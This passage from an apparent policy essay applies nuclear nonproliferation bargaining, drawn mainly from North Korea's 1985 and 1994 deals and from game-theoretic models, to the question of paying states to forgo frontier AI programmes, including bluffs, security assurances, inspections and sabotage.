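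Martin noticed in 1999 that contractors and South Korean businesses were acquiring a stake in the reactor project. Their stake might have made the project hard to stop, as Gilinsky feared, but it was not enough to keep the project going after 2002.

### Whether anyone copied North Korea

Evidence that another government copied North Korea is hard to find. In 1999 Martin thought it was too soon to say how widespread the practice might become. A government that had learned from North Korea would not say so, so the lack of a documented case proves little.

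The tactic was also much older than the Agreed Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence had noticed by 1975 that a few allies were trying to win concessions by suggesting they might build a bomb. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all done so at various times. The Central Intelligence Agency expected more cases, so governments hardly needed North Korea's example to think of it.

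Volpe includes two states that bargained in this way after 1994, Libya and Iran. Libya bought centrifuge equipment in the late 1990s and gave it up for sanctions relief in a deal announced in December 2003. However, its officials first offered only their chemical weapons and missiles, and may not have expected to negotiate over the nuclear programme, which would be odd if they had bought the centrifuges to trade them away. Iran's nuclear effort began in the 1980s, and it kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until others exposed it in 2002, although a government that wants payment for stopping a programme has to let the payer know that the programme exists.

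### When paying a state not to build can work

Political scientists have worked out more precisely when such payments make sense. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose power if the state built them. The two bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end, and the state can pay to build the weapons at any point.

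The state does not build if the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war or if building is expensive enough. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's short summary, explains that the rival can keep its money in both cases. When the state would otherwise build, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts them.

A hypothetical example shows why both sides gain. Suppose a bomb would win the state concessions worth 30 a year from its rival, and would cost 10 a year to build and keep. Building is then worth 20 a year to the state, so it should accept any yearly payment above 20 to abstain. The rival would lose 30 a year if the state built the bomb, so it should be willing to pay anything below 30. A payment of 25 leaves each side 5 better off than if the bomb were built, because they split the 10 saved by not building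 it.

If building cost 35, the state would not build and would get nothing. If it cost 1, the payment would have to be between 29 and 30, which is hardly better for the rival than letting the state build. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an earlier version of the model, explains that the rival loses all interest in a deal when weapons are too cheap. A state that wants payment therefore benefits if building is affordable but expensive enough to be worth avoiding.

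These deals hold because the rival knows that the state will build if the payments stop. In Spaniel's model, a working bargain normally leaves the state able to resume its program and requires repeated payments, the two features that critics of the North Korean deals complain about. Each payment buys another period without the weapon. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Spaniel, such bargains can fail if the state expects to lose the ability to build later. The state probably prefers to build while it can because it expects the payments to stop once it no longer can.

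Duck of Minerva notes that the simple version of the model leaves out secret programmes. That is a serious gap for the Korean case, because North Korea accepted oil for its plutonium freeze while it bought centrifuge parts. If the paying state cannot detect a secret programme, it may be paying for restraint it is not getting.

### Whether waiting raises the price

*Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) describes a different kind of moral hazard. In their theory, governments can make a deal only if costly conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely either early, when the state's programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The payer backs an early deal with the threat of sanctions and a late one with the threat of immediate conflict, but the late deal must still be more generous. A government that expects a generous late offer will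 therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past nuclear deals and found support for them.

North Korea fits the theory in 1994, when the United States was proposing sanctions and considering military action. It also got better terms than the Soviet Union had discussed in 1985. The Soviet Union had wanted interest on its loan, whereas KEDO asked for none and supplied free oil. However, the two offers came from different payers, and North Korea had accepted the first. It got the second because the Soviet Union never built the reactors, so there is no sign that North Korea had held out for better terms.

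Volpe disagrees about the value of waiting. A state that wants concessions must convince others that it will build the weapon if refused and abstain if paid. Getting closer to a bomb strengthens its threat but makes its promise harder to trust. The state also becomes less willing to stop, because scientists, officers and politicians come to depend on the programme. Volpe therefore thinks a state has most to gain when it has just become able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium but does not yet have enough for a bomb.

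The difference between 1994 and 2007 supports this view. By 2007 North Korea had tested a bomb, yet the other governments offered it less than before, and it was reluctant to disable its plants. A former senior American official told Volpe that the North Koreans seemed to decide "the juice was not worth the squeeze". But 1994 is an imperfect example of an early deal, because North Korea may already have separated up to 10 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for a bomb, and Volpe treats that amount as the line between a moderate threat and a severe one.

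### A small calculation

The incentive to make a threat depends on what it costs, how often it works, what it wins and what happens if it fails. Suppose a threat costs 20 to make and has an even chance of winning a payment of 100. If it fails, the payer imposes a penalty of 40. The expected payment is 50 and the expected cost is 40 (20 plus half of 40), so making the threat brings an expected gain of 10.

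Now suppose every state that complies already receives 70, and a successful threat raises this to 100. The threat adds 30 if it works, or 15 on average, but still costs 40, so a sensible government would not make it. The next table adds variations, including a bluff that costs 2, carries no penalty and works one time in 20.

| Situation | Expected extra payment | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
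| Full threat; compliant states receive nothing | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Full threat; compliant states receive 70, and no state can receive more than 100 | 15 | 40 | −25 |
| Full threat; compliant states receive 70, and a threat can win another 100 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Cheap bluff; compliant states receive nothing | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Cheap bluff; compliant states receive 70, and no state can receive more than 100 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

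The numbers are for a state that keeps its 70 when its threat fails. If it lost the 70, threatening would be an even worse idea.

Paying every compliant state thus removes the incentive to make threats only if the payer also limits the total it will pay any one state. If it pays a state another 100 for making trouble, the threat is as profitable as before. The regular payment does not need to be large, though, since anything above 20 is enough with the full threat and a maximum of 100.

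A payer could instead make threats less likely to succeed. In this example, with no regular payment, the full threat stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below about 43 per cent. A reputation for refusing some of the time would therefore be enough to deter it, although the payer would have to accept the consequences of those refusals.

### Which states could threaten an AI programme

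These works are about nuclear weapons, so applying them to AI is an inference. The number of states that could credibly threaten to build depends mainly on which AI systems the payer wants to prevent. Hardly any government could afford the largest training run that Belfield expects in 2030. Building is so expensive for most states that, in Spaniel's model, they would abstain without payment.

A much lower limit has the opposite problem, because almost any government could afford to reach it. About eighty H100 chips, which would have cost some $2.5 million in 2025, could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues within a year, though staff, power and a building would add to the cost. If the payer bought restraint from each government at a high price, many would seek payment, and each could easily go back to training. Controls on chips are a better way to enforce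 a limit that low.

Payment makes most sense for middle powers that could afford a frontier programme but would strain to do so. Even their threats to build one are often weaker than they look, because they need foreign chips. South Korea was in a similar position in the mid-1970s, when it had contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant but had not yet built either. According to Volpe, the United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea gave up the plant.

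Volpe treats this as a threat made too early. But Duck of Minerva counts South Korea among the successful cases of buying off a weapons programme, and the United States promised to maintain its military presence there. South Korea's demand for more protection may have failed but still secured the protection it already had.

A Gulf state that had only ordered its chips would be equally exposed, since the payer could cancel the export licence. Once it had installed the chips, its threat would be much more credible. After it had trained a dangerous model, it would have trouble selling restraint, because nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy. Its best time to bargain would be between installing the chips and finishing the model, which resembles the early stage Volpe describes for nuclear programmes.

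### How cheap a bluff would be

A government could bluff about building frontier AI with little expense or risk. It could announce a national frontier laboratory, hire a few well-known researchers and lease land for a data centre, then drop the plan without embarrassment by blaming the budget. North Korea had to break a treaty obligation when it kept inspectors out, and it risked sanctions for doing so. Announcing an AI programme breaks no treaty, so the payer would have no obvious reason to impose a penalty.

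In the table, a bluff with no penalty is worthwhile even if it works only one time in 20. The payer's best defence is to ask for proof. Chip suppliers know roughly what they have sold to a country, and inspectors can visit the site and check its electricity supply. But smuggled chips and rented computing power would make it harder to dismiss a claim as a bluff.

The payer should also avoid paying separately for inspections. The Kumchangri tunnel shows how a state might profit from looking suspicious, and an unexplained warehouse with a large power connection could be used the same way. If every recipient must admit inspectors to receive its regular payment, it cannot charge for each inspection.

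### Which states should be eligible

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks how the nuclear powers could get other states to disarm at the lowest cost. He describes two rivals deciding whether to build the bomb. Let *z* be the influence that a state would gain over an unarmed rival, *c* the cost of building, and *d* the sanction for staying outside the treaty. The payment, *a*, must then satisfy

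*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

If the bomb is worth 50 to a state, costs 20 to build and would bring a sanction of 10, the state needs a payment of at least 20 to join. If the bomb is worth only 25, the state will join without payment.

A single offer to everyone is simple to negotiate but expensive, because it has to satisfy the most demanding state the payer wants to include. Suppose nine states need 5 each to join and one needs 60. Paying all ten the same amount would cost 600, while paying each what it needs would cost 105. Verdier therefore recommends offering the treaty's standard terms to states that lose little by joining, and adding an individual deal for those that lose more. The most expensive states would get no deal, and the nuclear powers would impose sanctions on them.

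He finds this pattern in the history of the NPT. Mexico, Peru and Morocco joined on the standard terms. The United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan individually, and also offered South Korea reassurance. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Sweden was also content with the treaty's terms, although its prime minister had told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons fairly quickly. He said it had no desire to, but that this would depend on West Germany. Sweden's ability to build a weapon quickly did not make it expensive to persuade. If a payer gave the most to the states with the most chips, it might spend heavily on some that never wanted a frontier AI programme.

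Verdier also assumes that everyone knows what each state would lose by joining. A real payer does not, so a state may exaggerate its ambitions to get an individual deal. Paying every compliant state protects against this but can waste money. In the earlier example, a regular payment of 21 to each of 100 states would cost 2,100. A state that threatens gets 50 on average, so the regular payment saves money only if more than 42 states would otherwise make threats. Far fewer states than that could threaten to develop frontier AI.

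The calculation changes if the payer can provide the benefit cheaply. Hosted access to a model might be worth 21 to each recipient and cost the payer only 5. Covering 100 states would then cost 500, and the scheme would save money if more than ten would otherwise make threats. O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to this approach, since it offers AI benefits to all members, with particular attention to poorer ones. Under it, a well-behaved country would also not have received more by starting a dangerous programme.

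States with real programmes would still want something extra for closing them. The payer could limit this extra payment to facilities that already existed on a fixed past date, and pay no more than they had cost to build. Nobody would then profit from building a data centre just to be paid for closing it. But this price would not persuade a government that sincerely wanted its programme, because it would value the programme above the cost of the equipment. To persuade such a state, the payer would have to exceed its own maximum, and other states would notice.

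### What it costs to refuse

The critics are right that payments can encourage threats, but refusing to pay also carries risks. Martin reports that sceptics of the Agreed Framework preferred stronger deterrence, a faster arms build-up and, if necessary, a preventive attack. In 1994 that could have meant a war in Korea. After the oil shipments stopped in late 2002, North Korea restarted the plutonium production that the freeze had halted. By Klingner's own figures, it had one or two weapons at the end of the 1990s and enough material for about ten in early 2007.

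A payer has to weigh these costs against those of the threats its payment would encourage. Suppose settling one case costs 100, each imitator later costs another 50, and refusing does harm worth 300. Paying is better if there are fewer than four imitators. With North Korea, the harm from refusing was large and few imitators are known, so the case for paying in 1994 was strong even if North Korea behaved like a blackmailer.

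Paying states to forgo frontier AI might attract more imitators than paying North Korea did, because bluffing is easy, but the payer would often have better alternatives. If a state has only ordered its chips, the supplier can refuse to ship them without risking a war, so it has little reason to pay for restraint. Once the chips are running, the options would probably be to pay, impose sanctions, sabotage the programme or accept it, which is much closer to the choice the United States faced in 1994.

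## Security fears that payments leave in place

How much a government must be paid to give up a working programme depends partly on why it wants the programme. If it needs electricity, it can accept a power station built by someone else, and if it wants prestige, an impressive power station may be enough. A ruler who expects a foreign army to overthrow him gains little from either, because he can benefit only if he survives. North Korea has had all three motives at one time or another.

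### Electricity, prestige and early interest in the bomb

The case for an economic motive is strongest for the 1950s and early 1960s. In 1956 Kim Il Sung toured the Soviet plant at Obninsk, the first to supply nuclear electricity to a civilian grid. Two years later more than 120,000 people saw a Soviet exhibition in Pyongyang on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. North Korean physicists wrote about the industrial uses of radioactive isotopes and calculated how much coal a kilogram of uranium could replace.

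North Korea's government was in no hurry to get a reactor. Its economic plan for 1961 to 1967 listed the small Soviet research reactor after a long series of conventional power stations and factories. In 1962 officials asked Moscow to postpone deliveries for the reactor because they were short of foreign currency. By 1964 hydropower supplied 96 per cent of the country's electricity, so it had cheaper options than nuclear power.

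Yet North Korean officials were already asking about nuclear weapons. *The Kims' Obsession* (Litwak and Weathersby, 2005) draws on records of North Korean conversations with Soviet and East European diplomats. In August 1962 the foreign minister complained to the Soviet ambassador that the Americans had a large stockpile while his country was "forbidden even to think about" making nuclear weapons. The next year the East German ambassador reported that the North Koreans were looking for any information they could get about such weapons. In secret talks with South Korea in 1972, Kim suggested that the two Koreas develop the bomb together. Szalontai and Radchenko suspect that he wanted to frighten the South or find out what it was planning.

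These two sets of evidence can both be right. A foreign minister can resent a rule without planning to break it, and a government rushing to build bombs would hardly have postponed its first reactor in the same year. The early programme was probably mainly civilian, run by leaders who were interested in weapons but did not yet have the means to pursue them. Nobody has found a record of Kim deciding to build a bomb in those years, but this proves little because North Korea's own archives remain closed.

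By the 1970s the motives were more mixed. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, and North Korea had been short of energy since 1958. In January 1977 Soviet officials noted that North Korea was insisting on a power station for prestige. Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that the leadership wanted both a civilian and a military capability. It chose a reactor well suited to making plutonium, but built it above ground and for a long time rarely produced plutonium. Kim did not have to choose among his aims, because the same reactor could supply electricity, impress foreigners, provide bomb material and give diplomats something to trade.

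### How the motives changed

Hecker analyses the programme with three models from the political scientist Scott Sagan. In the security model, states build nuclear weapons because they fear attack. In the domestic politics model, the weapons serve a ruler, the army or the scientists. In the norms model, the decision to build them depends on whether governments think a respectable modern state should have them.

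Hecker thinks security was North Korea's main motive throughout. American aircraft had devastated the country in the Korean War, and the United States had threatened to use nuclear weapons. China refused to share its nuclear secrets after its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis made North Korea doubt that Moscow would protect its allies. Litwak and Weathersby find a fear of abandonment alongside the fear of attack. In 1963 Kim told the Soviet ambassador that North Korea's mountains would absorb much of an atomic attack. By 1986 he was telling the East German leader, Erich Honecker, that two American warheads would be enough to destroy the country.

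Domestic politics mattered more later. The regime used foreign threats to justify hardship, but according to Hecker it did not directly tell the public that the country needed nuclear weapons until 2003. The bomb also brought diplomatic attention. Three weeks after the first test in 2006, officials told Hecker that North Korea was now a nuclear power and wanted to discuss arms control rather than its own disarmament. He attributes the second test, in 2009, more to diplomatic and domestic aims than to any new danger. A payer therefore had to replace more benefits in 2009 than in 1985, even if the original fear had not changed.

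Kim Jong Un still gives security as his reason for keeping nuclear weapons. In June 2026 he called nuclear status "the only way to cope with unpredictable global security", according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (2026). His public statements are not reliable evidence of his motives, because he benefits from his people's fear of foreigners, but the archives show that his grandfather expressed similar fears in private.

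Whether North Korea needed a bomb to be safe is less clear. Perkovich (2015), in *Why the Iran Nuclear Deal Is Not the North Korea Deal*, points out that North Korean artillery could already do terrible damage to Seoul. In June 1994 the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Washington not to bomb Yongbyon. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, argue that South Korea's reluctance to see force used explains the outcome better than any failure of American diplomacy. South Korea was never willing to accept the consequences of using force, as Israel was against Iraq, Syria and Iran.

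By that account, North Korea was safer than its leaders believed. But its safety depended on South Korean President Kim Young-sam's fear of war and on an army that was decaying during the 1990s. Kim said 14 years later that he regretted stopping the strike. North Korea's leaders had reason to want a more dependable deterrent.

### How fear changes the price

A small calculation shows why a frightened government is expensive to pay. Let *L* be the value a ruler places on staying in power. Let *x* be the chance that foreigners overthrow him if he gives up the programme, and *y* the chance if he keeps it. He can enjoy a payment *B* only if he survives, so he should accept when

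(1 − *x*)(*L* + *B*) > (1 − *y*)*L*,

which means that

*B* > (*x* − *y*)*L* / (1 − *x*).

Suppose that *L* is 1,000, *x* is 20 per cent and *y* is 5 per cent. The ruler then needs a payment of about 188. If a believable promise not to attack reduces *x* to 8 per cent, he needs only about 33. The promise saves the payer far more than finding a cheaper reactor could.

Threats can also lower the price. If the payer threatens to attack the programme and *y* rises to 20 per cent, the ruler should give it up without any payment. But the same threat may convince him that the payer wants him gone whatever he does. If *x* rises to 35 per cent as well, the required payment goes up to about 231. Hecker observed a similar pattern in North Korea, which slowed its programme when it thought relations with the United States were improving, but not when it felt threatened.

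### What the bargains of 1985 and 1994 did about it

The Soviet bargain of 1985 offered North Korea no protection against the American forces in South Korea, which Moscow could not have removed. Moscow could offer protection through its alliance, and was supplying aircraft at the time, but this depended on good relations between the two countries. When the Soviet Union moved to establish diplomatic relations with South Korea in 1990, North Korea's foreign minister threatened to seek a nuclear deterrent.

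The United States could address the fear more directly in 1994, because it was the country North Korea feared. It promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and steps towards normal relations. A security assurance can be a promise not to attack a state or a promise to defend it, and the United States offered North Korea only the first kind. The assurance covered only nuclear weapons, so it did not rule out a conventional air raid, and American troops stayed in South Korea.

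Hecker cites the work of Robert Carlin and John Lewis, who believe that Kim Il Sung had decided to engage the United States and even accept its troops in South Korea as a hedge against China and Russia. In their view, North Korea considered the political clauses the most important part of the agreement, which fits Lawrence's reading of the reactors as a path to normal relations. Washington saw the agreement mainly as a way to stop North Korea's plutonium production.

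Political progress came late. In October 2000 a senior North Korean officer, Vice-Marshal Jo Myong-rok, visited the White House, and the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other. Hecker thinks this was the first sign to North Korea that the United States recognised its right to exist. Clinton left office three months later. In January 2002 George W. Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil". That October, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, Kang Sok-ju, told an American envoy that if his country disarmed under pressure it would end up like Yugoslavia or the Taliban, "to be beaten to death".

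Litwak and Weathersby suggested in 2005 that a credible American assurance of the regime's survival might be the crux of any new deal. In 2010 Hecker thought North Korea would need much more than another assurance, because it had already received many and still felt threatened. It had also tested two bombs since 2005, so it could now weigh any American promise against the protection of its own weapons.

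Security assurances are also less likely to work if the regime depends on having an enemy. Hecker notes that the American threat helps North Korea's leaders justify sacrifice and isolation, so removing it could weaken them at home. But a dictator who decides that disarmament will help him survive has no opposition party to persuade. No assurance lasted long enough to show which would have mattered more.

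### Why the nuclear issue did not stay separate

The Clinton administration tried to keep the nuclear bargain separate from most of its other disputes with North Korea, hoping that success on plutonium would make the others easier to resolve. Martin argues that this separation is very hard to maintain with an adversary, because a legislature will not keep rewarding a state for restraint in one area while the state looks more dangerous in others.

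Several of the disputes that damaged the Agreed Framework had nothing to do with reactors. South Korea suspended its cooperation with KEDO in 1996 after a North Korean submarine entered its waters. When North Korean troops went into the demilitarised zone that year, the US Senate considered withholding KEDO's money until the secretary of state certified nine months without a violation of the 1953 armistice. Washington also imposed sanctions over North Korean missile sales to Pakistan. Missiles were especially difficult to separate from the nuclear dispute, because a long-range missile made people suspect that North Korea was developing a warhead for it.

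North Korea also tied the issues together. From the start it wanted American troops withdrawn and a peace arrangement to replace the armistice. It treated military exercises such as Team Spirit as part of the same threat. Martin reports that NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia convinced the North Koreans that the United States was prepared to attack them, and Kang was still citing Yugoslavia three years later.

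By 1999 the Clinton administration had largely given up on separation and was exploring a broader bargain that would include missiles. Martin doubted this would work either, because North Korea would have to believe that the new benefits were not "poison carrots" meant to undermine its government. American officials made that harder to believe whenever they defended the aid to voters as a way of changing North Korea.

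Perkovich drew a different lesson from the Agreed Framework in 2015, while the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran. Because the Korean text called for full normalisation of relations, either side could cite slow progress on almost anything as a breach. He expected the narrower Iranian deal to be easier to insulate from other disputes. But when Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, one of his complaints was that it did not address Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. A later government can still cite a dispute that the text omits as a reason to withdraw.

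### Four other states

South Korea is the most encouraging case. It began trying to build a nuclear weapon in 1969, as the Nixon administration was asking Asian allies to do more for their own defence. According to Szalontai and Radchenko, the United States consistently blocked the weapons effort but let South Korea build civilian power stations. The United States also kept troops in South Korea and promised to defend it. Perkovich credits the American nuclear guarantee with reducing the risk that South Korea and Japan would build their own bombs in response to North Korea's.

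The United States could do this because it was South Korea's ally. It could not reassure North Korea in the same way, because it was the country North Korea feared. The forces that reassured the South also frightened the North. A payer that protects one state may therefore lead its neighbour to demand more in return for restraint.

In 1994 Russia, the state Ukraine had most reason to fear, joined the United States and Britain in pledging to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. In exchange for these pledges and Russian fuel for its nuclear power stations, Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia supplied the fuel, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain, which had not promised to defend Ukraine militarily, sent weapons but not troops.

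Ukraine is an imperfect comparison for North Korea, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn the warheads into a usable deterrent. But the Ukrainian case shows that a payer can deliver all of the material benefit and still break the security promise.

In 2011, eight years after Libya agreed to give up its centrifuges, NATO aircraft attacked Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament deal had been a way of preparing Libya for attack. But no Western government had planned the uprising when the deal was made in 2003, and Libya had been far from having a bomb. A bomb might not have saved Gaddafi from his own people, but it might have deterred NATO, and a ruler considering a similar deal would notice that.

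Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief, but it kept enough equipment to resume higher enrichment. Perkovich considered this an advantage because Iran would keep a latent deterrent and so had more reason to comply, whereas North Korea would have had none left if it had completed the Agreed Framework. He also thought that American and Israeli military threats would diminish decisively if Iran assured both countries that it was not seeking a bomb.

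That expectation was wrong. The Washington Times (2026) dates Iran's first steps away from the limits to May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in a 12-day war, and in September the European members of the deal restored the earlier UN sanctions. Tabaar (2025), in *An Obituary for the JCPOA*, treats that as the effective end of the agreement. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire agreed in June broke down within two weeks, but talks continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

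The attacks on Iran mostly show that nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without yet having one, is a weak deterrent, because it gives an enemy a reason to attack without giving the state the means to retaliate. North Korea's leaders could easily conclude that Iran suffered because it stopped short of a bomb. But Iran had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal before it was attacked, and the attackers might have had less reason to strike if it had stayed within them. The United States had left the deal first, so nobody can tell whether continued compliance would have protected Iran.

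These are also the examples that frightened governments remember. South Africa dismantled its few bombs around 1990, and nobody has invaded it since. But its main security fears were receding at the time, which may explain both why it disarmed and why nobody invaded. Promises not to attack seem to work best for states that face little threat anyway, while a promise of defence works best when the protector has forces in place and its own reasons to stay.

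### Why access to a rival's model does not reassure

Hecker and Martin wrote about nuclear weapons, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference. A government might fear that a rival's AI will find weaknesses in its military networks, guide better weapons or make its industries uncompetitive. If the rival offers access to a model in exchange for restraint, *B* in the inequality above rises but *x* does not fall. The rival still owns the model, can keep a stronger one for itself, and can end the service in a crisis.

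Access to a foreign company's AI might even increase a state's security fears, because its ministries would have to trust that company with the questions they send. North Korea accepted dependence on its suppliers in 1994, but that bargain was also supposed to end American hostility.

The most direct remedy is for the payer to limit its own AI development. The American withdrawal of nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991 is a rough precedent. The United States gave up little by withdrawing them, but the danger to North Korea remained, because American weapons based elsewhere could still reach it.

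A limit on frontier training would be a much bigger concession for an AI leader. The United States would be unlikely to accept one for the sake of a middle power while China remained free to continue. If both countries agreed to halt, as Scher and colleagues propose, other states would also have less to fear and might want less payment for joining. A payer could offer something narrower, such as a promise not to use AI to attack the recipient's power grid or nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be much harder to verify than a training limit, because inspectors can count chips and estimate the size of a training run but can't easily check what a government does with a finished model.

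The payer's restraint reassures the recipient only if the payer is the state it fears. A Gulf state may be more worried about a neighbour, just as Sweden's nuclear restraint in the 1960s depended on what West Germany did. The neighbour would then have to accept limits too, or someone would have to protect the recipient from it.

### Defensive tools and inspection rights

Defensive AI tools could reduce some of the danger even without a general limit on frontier AI. A payer might help the recipient find and repair flaws in its software, detect intrusions or screen orders for dangerous biological material. Unlike a subsidised chatbot, these tools would make an attack less likely to succeed.

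The recipient would still have good reason to be careful. A model that can find flaws for repair can usually help someone exploit them, and the payer might keep some discoveries to itself. If the payer's staff needed access to the recipient's networks, that access could look like espionage. Running the model on the recipient's own computers and letting local experts examine it would help, but the payer would then lose some control over how the recipient used it. Better network security also would not protect a country from losing its main industries to a rival's AI companies, so the deal would need trade terms or a share of the income to address that fear.

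An AI recipient could ask to inspect the payer's large data centres, much as North Korea once demanded inspection of American bases in the South. This would be most useful if the payer had accepted a limit of its own, because the recipient could learn of a violation while it still had time to respond. The recipient could also keep some chips under seal on its own territory, with the right to use them again if the payer broke its promise. North Korea had a similar remedy during the freeze because its reactor was still intact.

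Iran's recent experience shows how fear can prevent inspection. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect the information inspectors gathered. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

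The worry is reasonable, though Iran may well be using the threat as an excuse. An inspector's report on a plant's location and condition is useful to someone planning to bomb it, and a list of data centres with their power lines and cooling systems would carry the same risk. An AI agreement would need strict rules on who could see such information, and probably a promise not to attack declared sites.

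### Alliances and the threat of sabotage

A promise of defence could persuade a friendly middle power to forgo its own frontier AI programme, much as American protection helped persuade South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme. An AI guarantee might commit the protector to help repel a major cyberattack, restore damaged services and provide its best defensive systems in a crisis. For the guarantee to be believable, the two sides would need to train together and install some of the systems beforehand. A promise only to send help later would be less believable, like the assurances Ukraine received when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

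Such a guarantee would not suit a state whose main fear was the protector itself. It might also alarm the recipient's neighbours, who could not be sure that the systems were only defensive. The protector might stop a cyberattack but still let its own companies dominate the recipient's economy.

A powerful rival might rely instead on its ability to sabotage the other side's programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, they could sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hesitate to race ahead because it would expect this response. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

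The ability to sabotage each other's data centres could make a bargain between the United States and China easier to keep, because each would have a remedy if the other cheated. It offers much less to a middle power that cannot reach American or Chinese data centres, since that state could be sabotaged without being able to threaten sabotage in return.

The strikes on Iran also suggest limits to what sabotage can achieve. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to Murphy. But inspectors have since been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. The last figure was 440.9 kilograms, which the IAEA's director general said could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment site, at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the bombing. Destroying a data centre would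 likewise be easier than finding every copy of the model trained there.

The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. A state that expects an attack will hide or bury its data centres and keep inspectors away, which makes its rivals less sure of what it is doing and more tempted to strike. A payer that wants inspection therefore has to give up threatening sabotage, at least against sites the recipient has declared and opened to inspectors.

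### States that mainly want growth

Many governments don't expect a rival to attack them with AI. They want better hospitals, more productive companies and jobs for their engineers. For them *x* is close to *y*, so the security part of the price almost disappears, and money or reliable model access may be enough. Some may still want a national model for prestige or for their own language, and a payer could support a smaller one that stays within the agreed limits.

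A payer can learn something about a state's motives by offering a substitute for what it requests. If a state says it wants AI for its health service, the payer can offer hosted models and training for doctors instead of a large stock of chips. If the state accepts, that suggests its motive is economic. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the state might want a weapon or might only doubt that the service will last. In 1994 North Korea refused cheaper power stations in place of reactors, and researchers still disagree about why.

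A payment may stop being enough if a neighbour later acquires threatening AI systems, because a government that only wanted growth may then want protection too. Drawing on the Korean case, Hecker advises paying attention to why states want the weapon, since their motives can change and a programme becomes harder to reverse the longer it succeeds. It would help to review the bargain whenever the recipient's security changes, before it has its own programme to defend. In 1967 the Soviet Union might have satisfied North Korea's wish for electricity and prestige more cheaply than in 1985, but Kim Il Sung already feared an American attack, and a power station would not have removed that fear.
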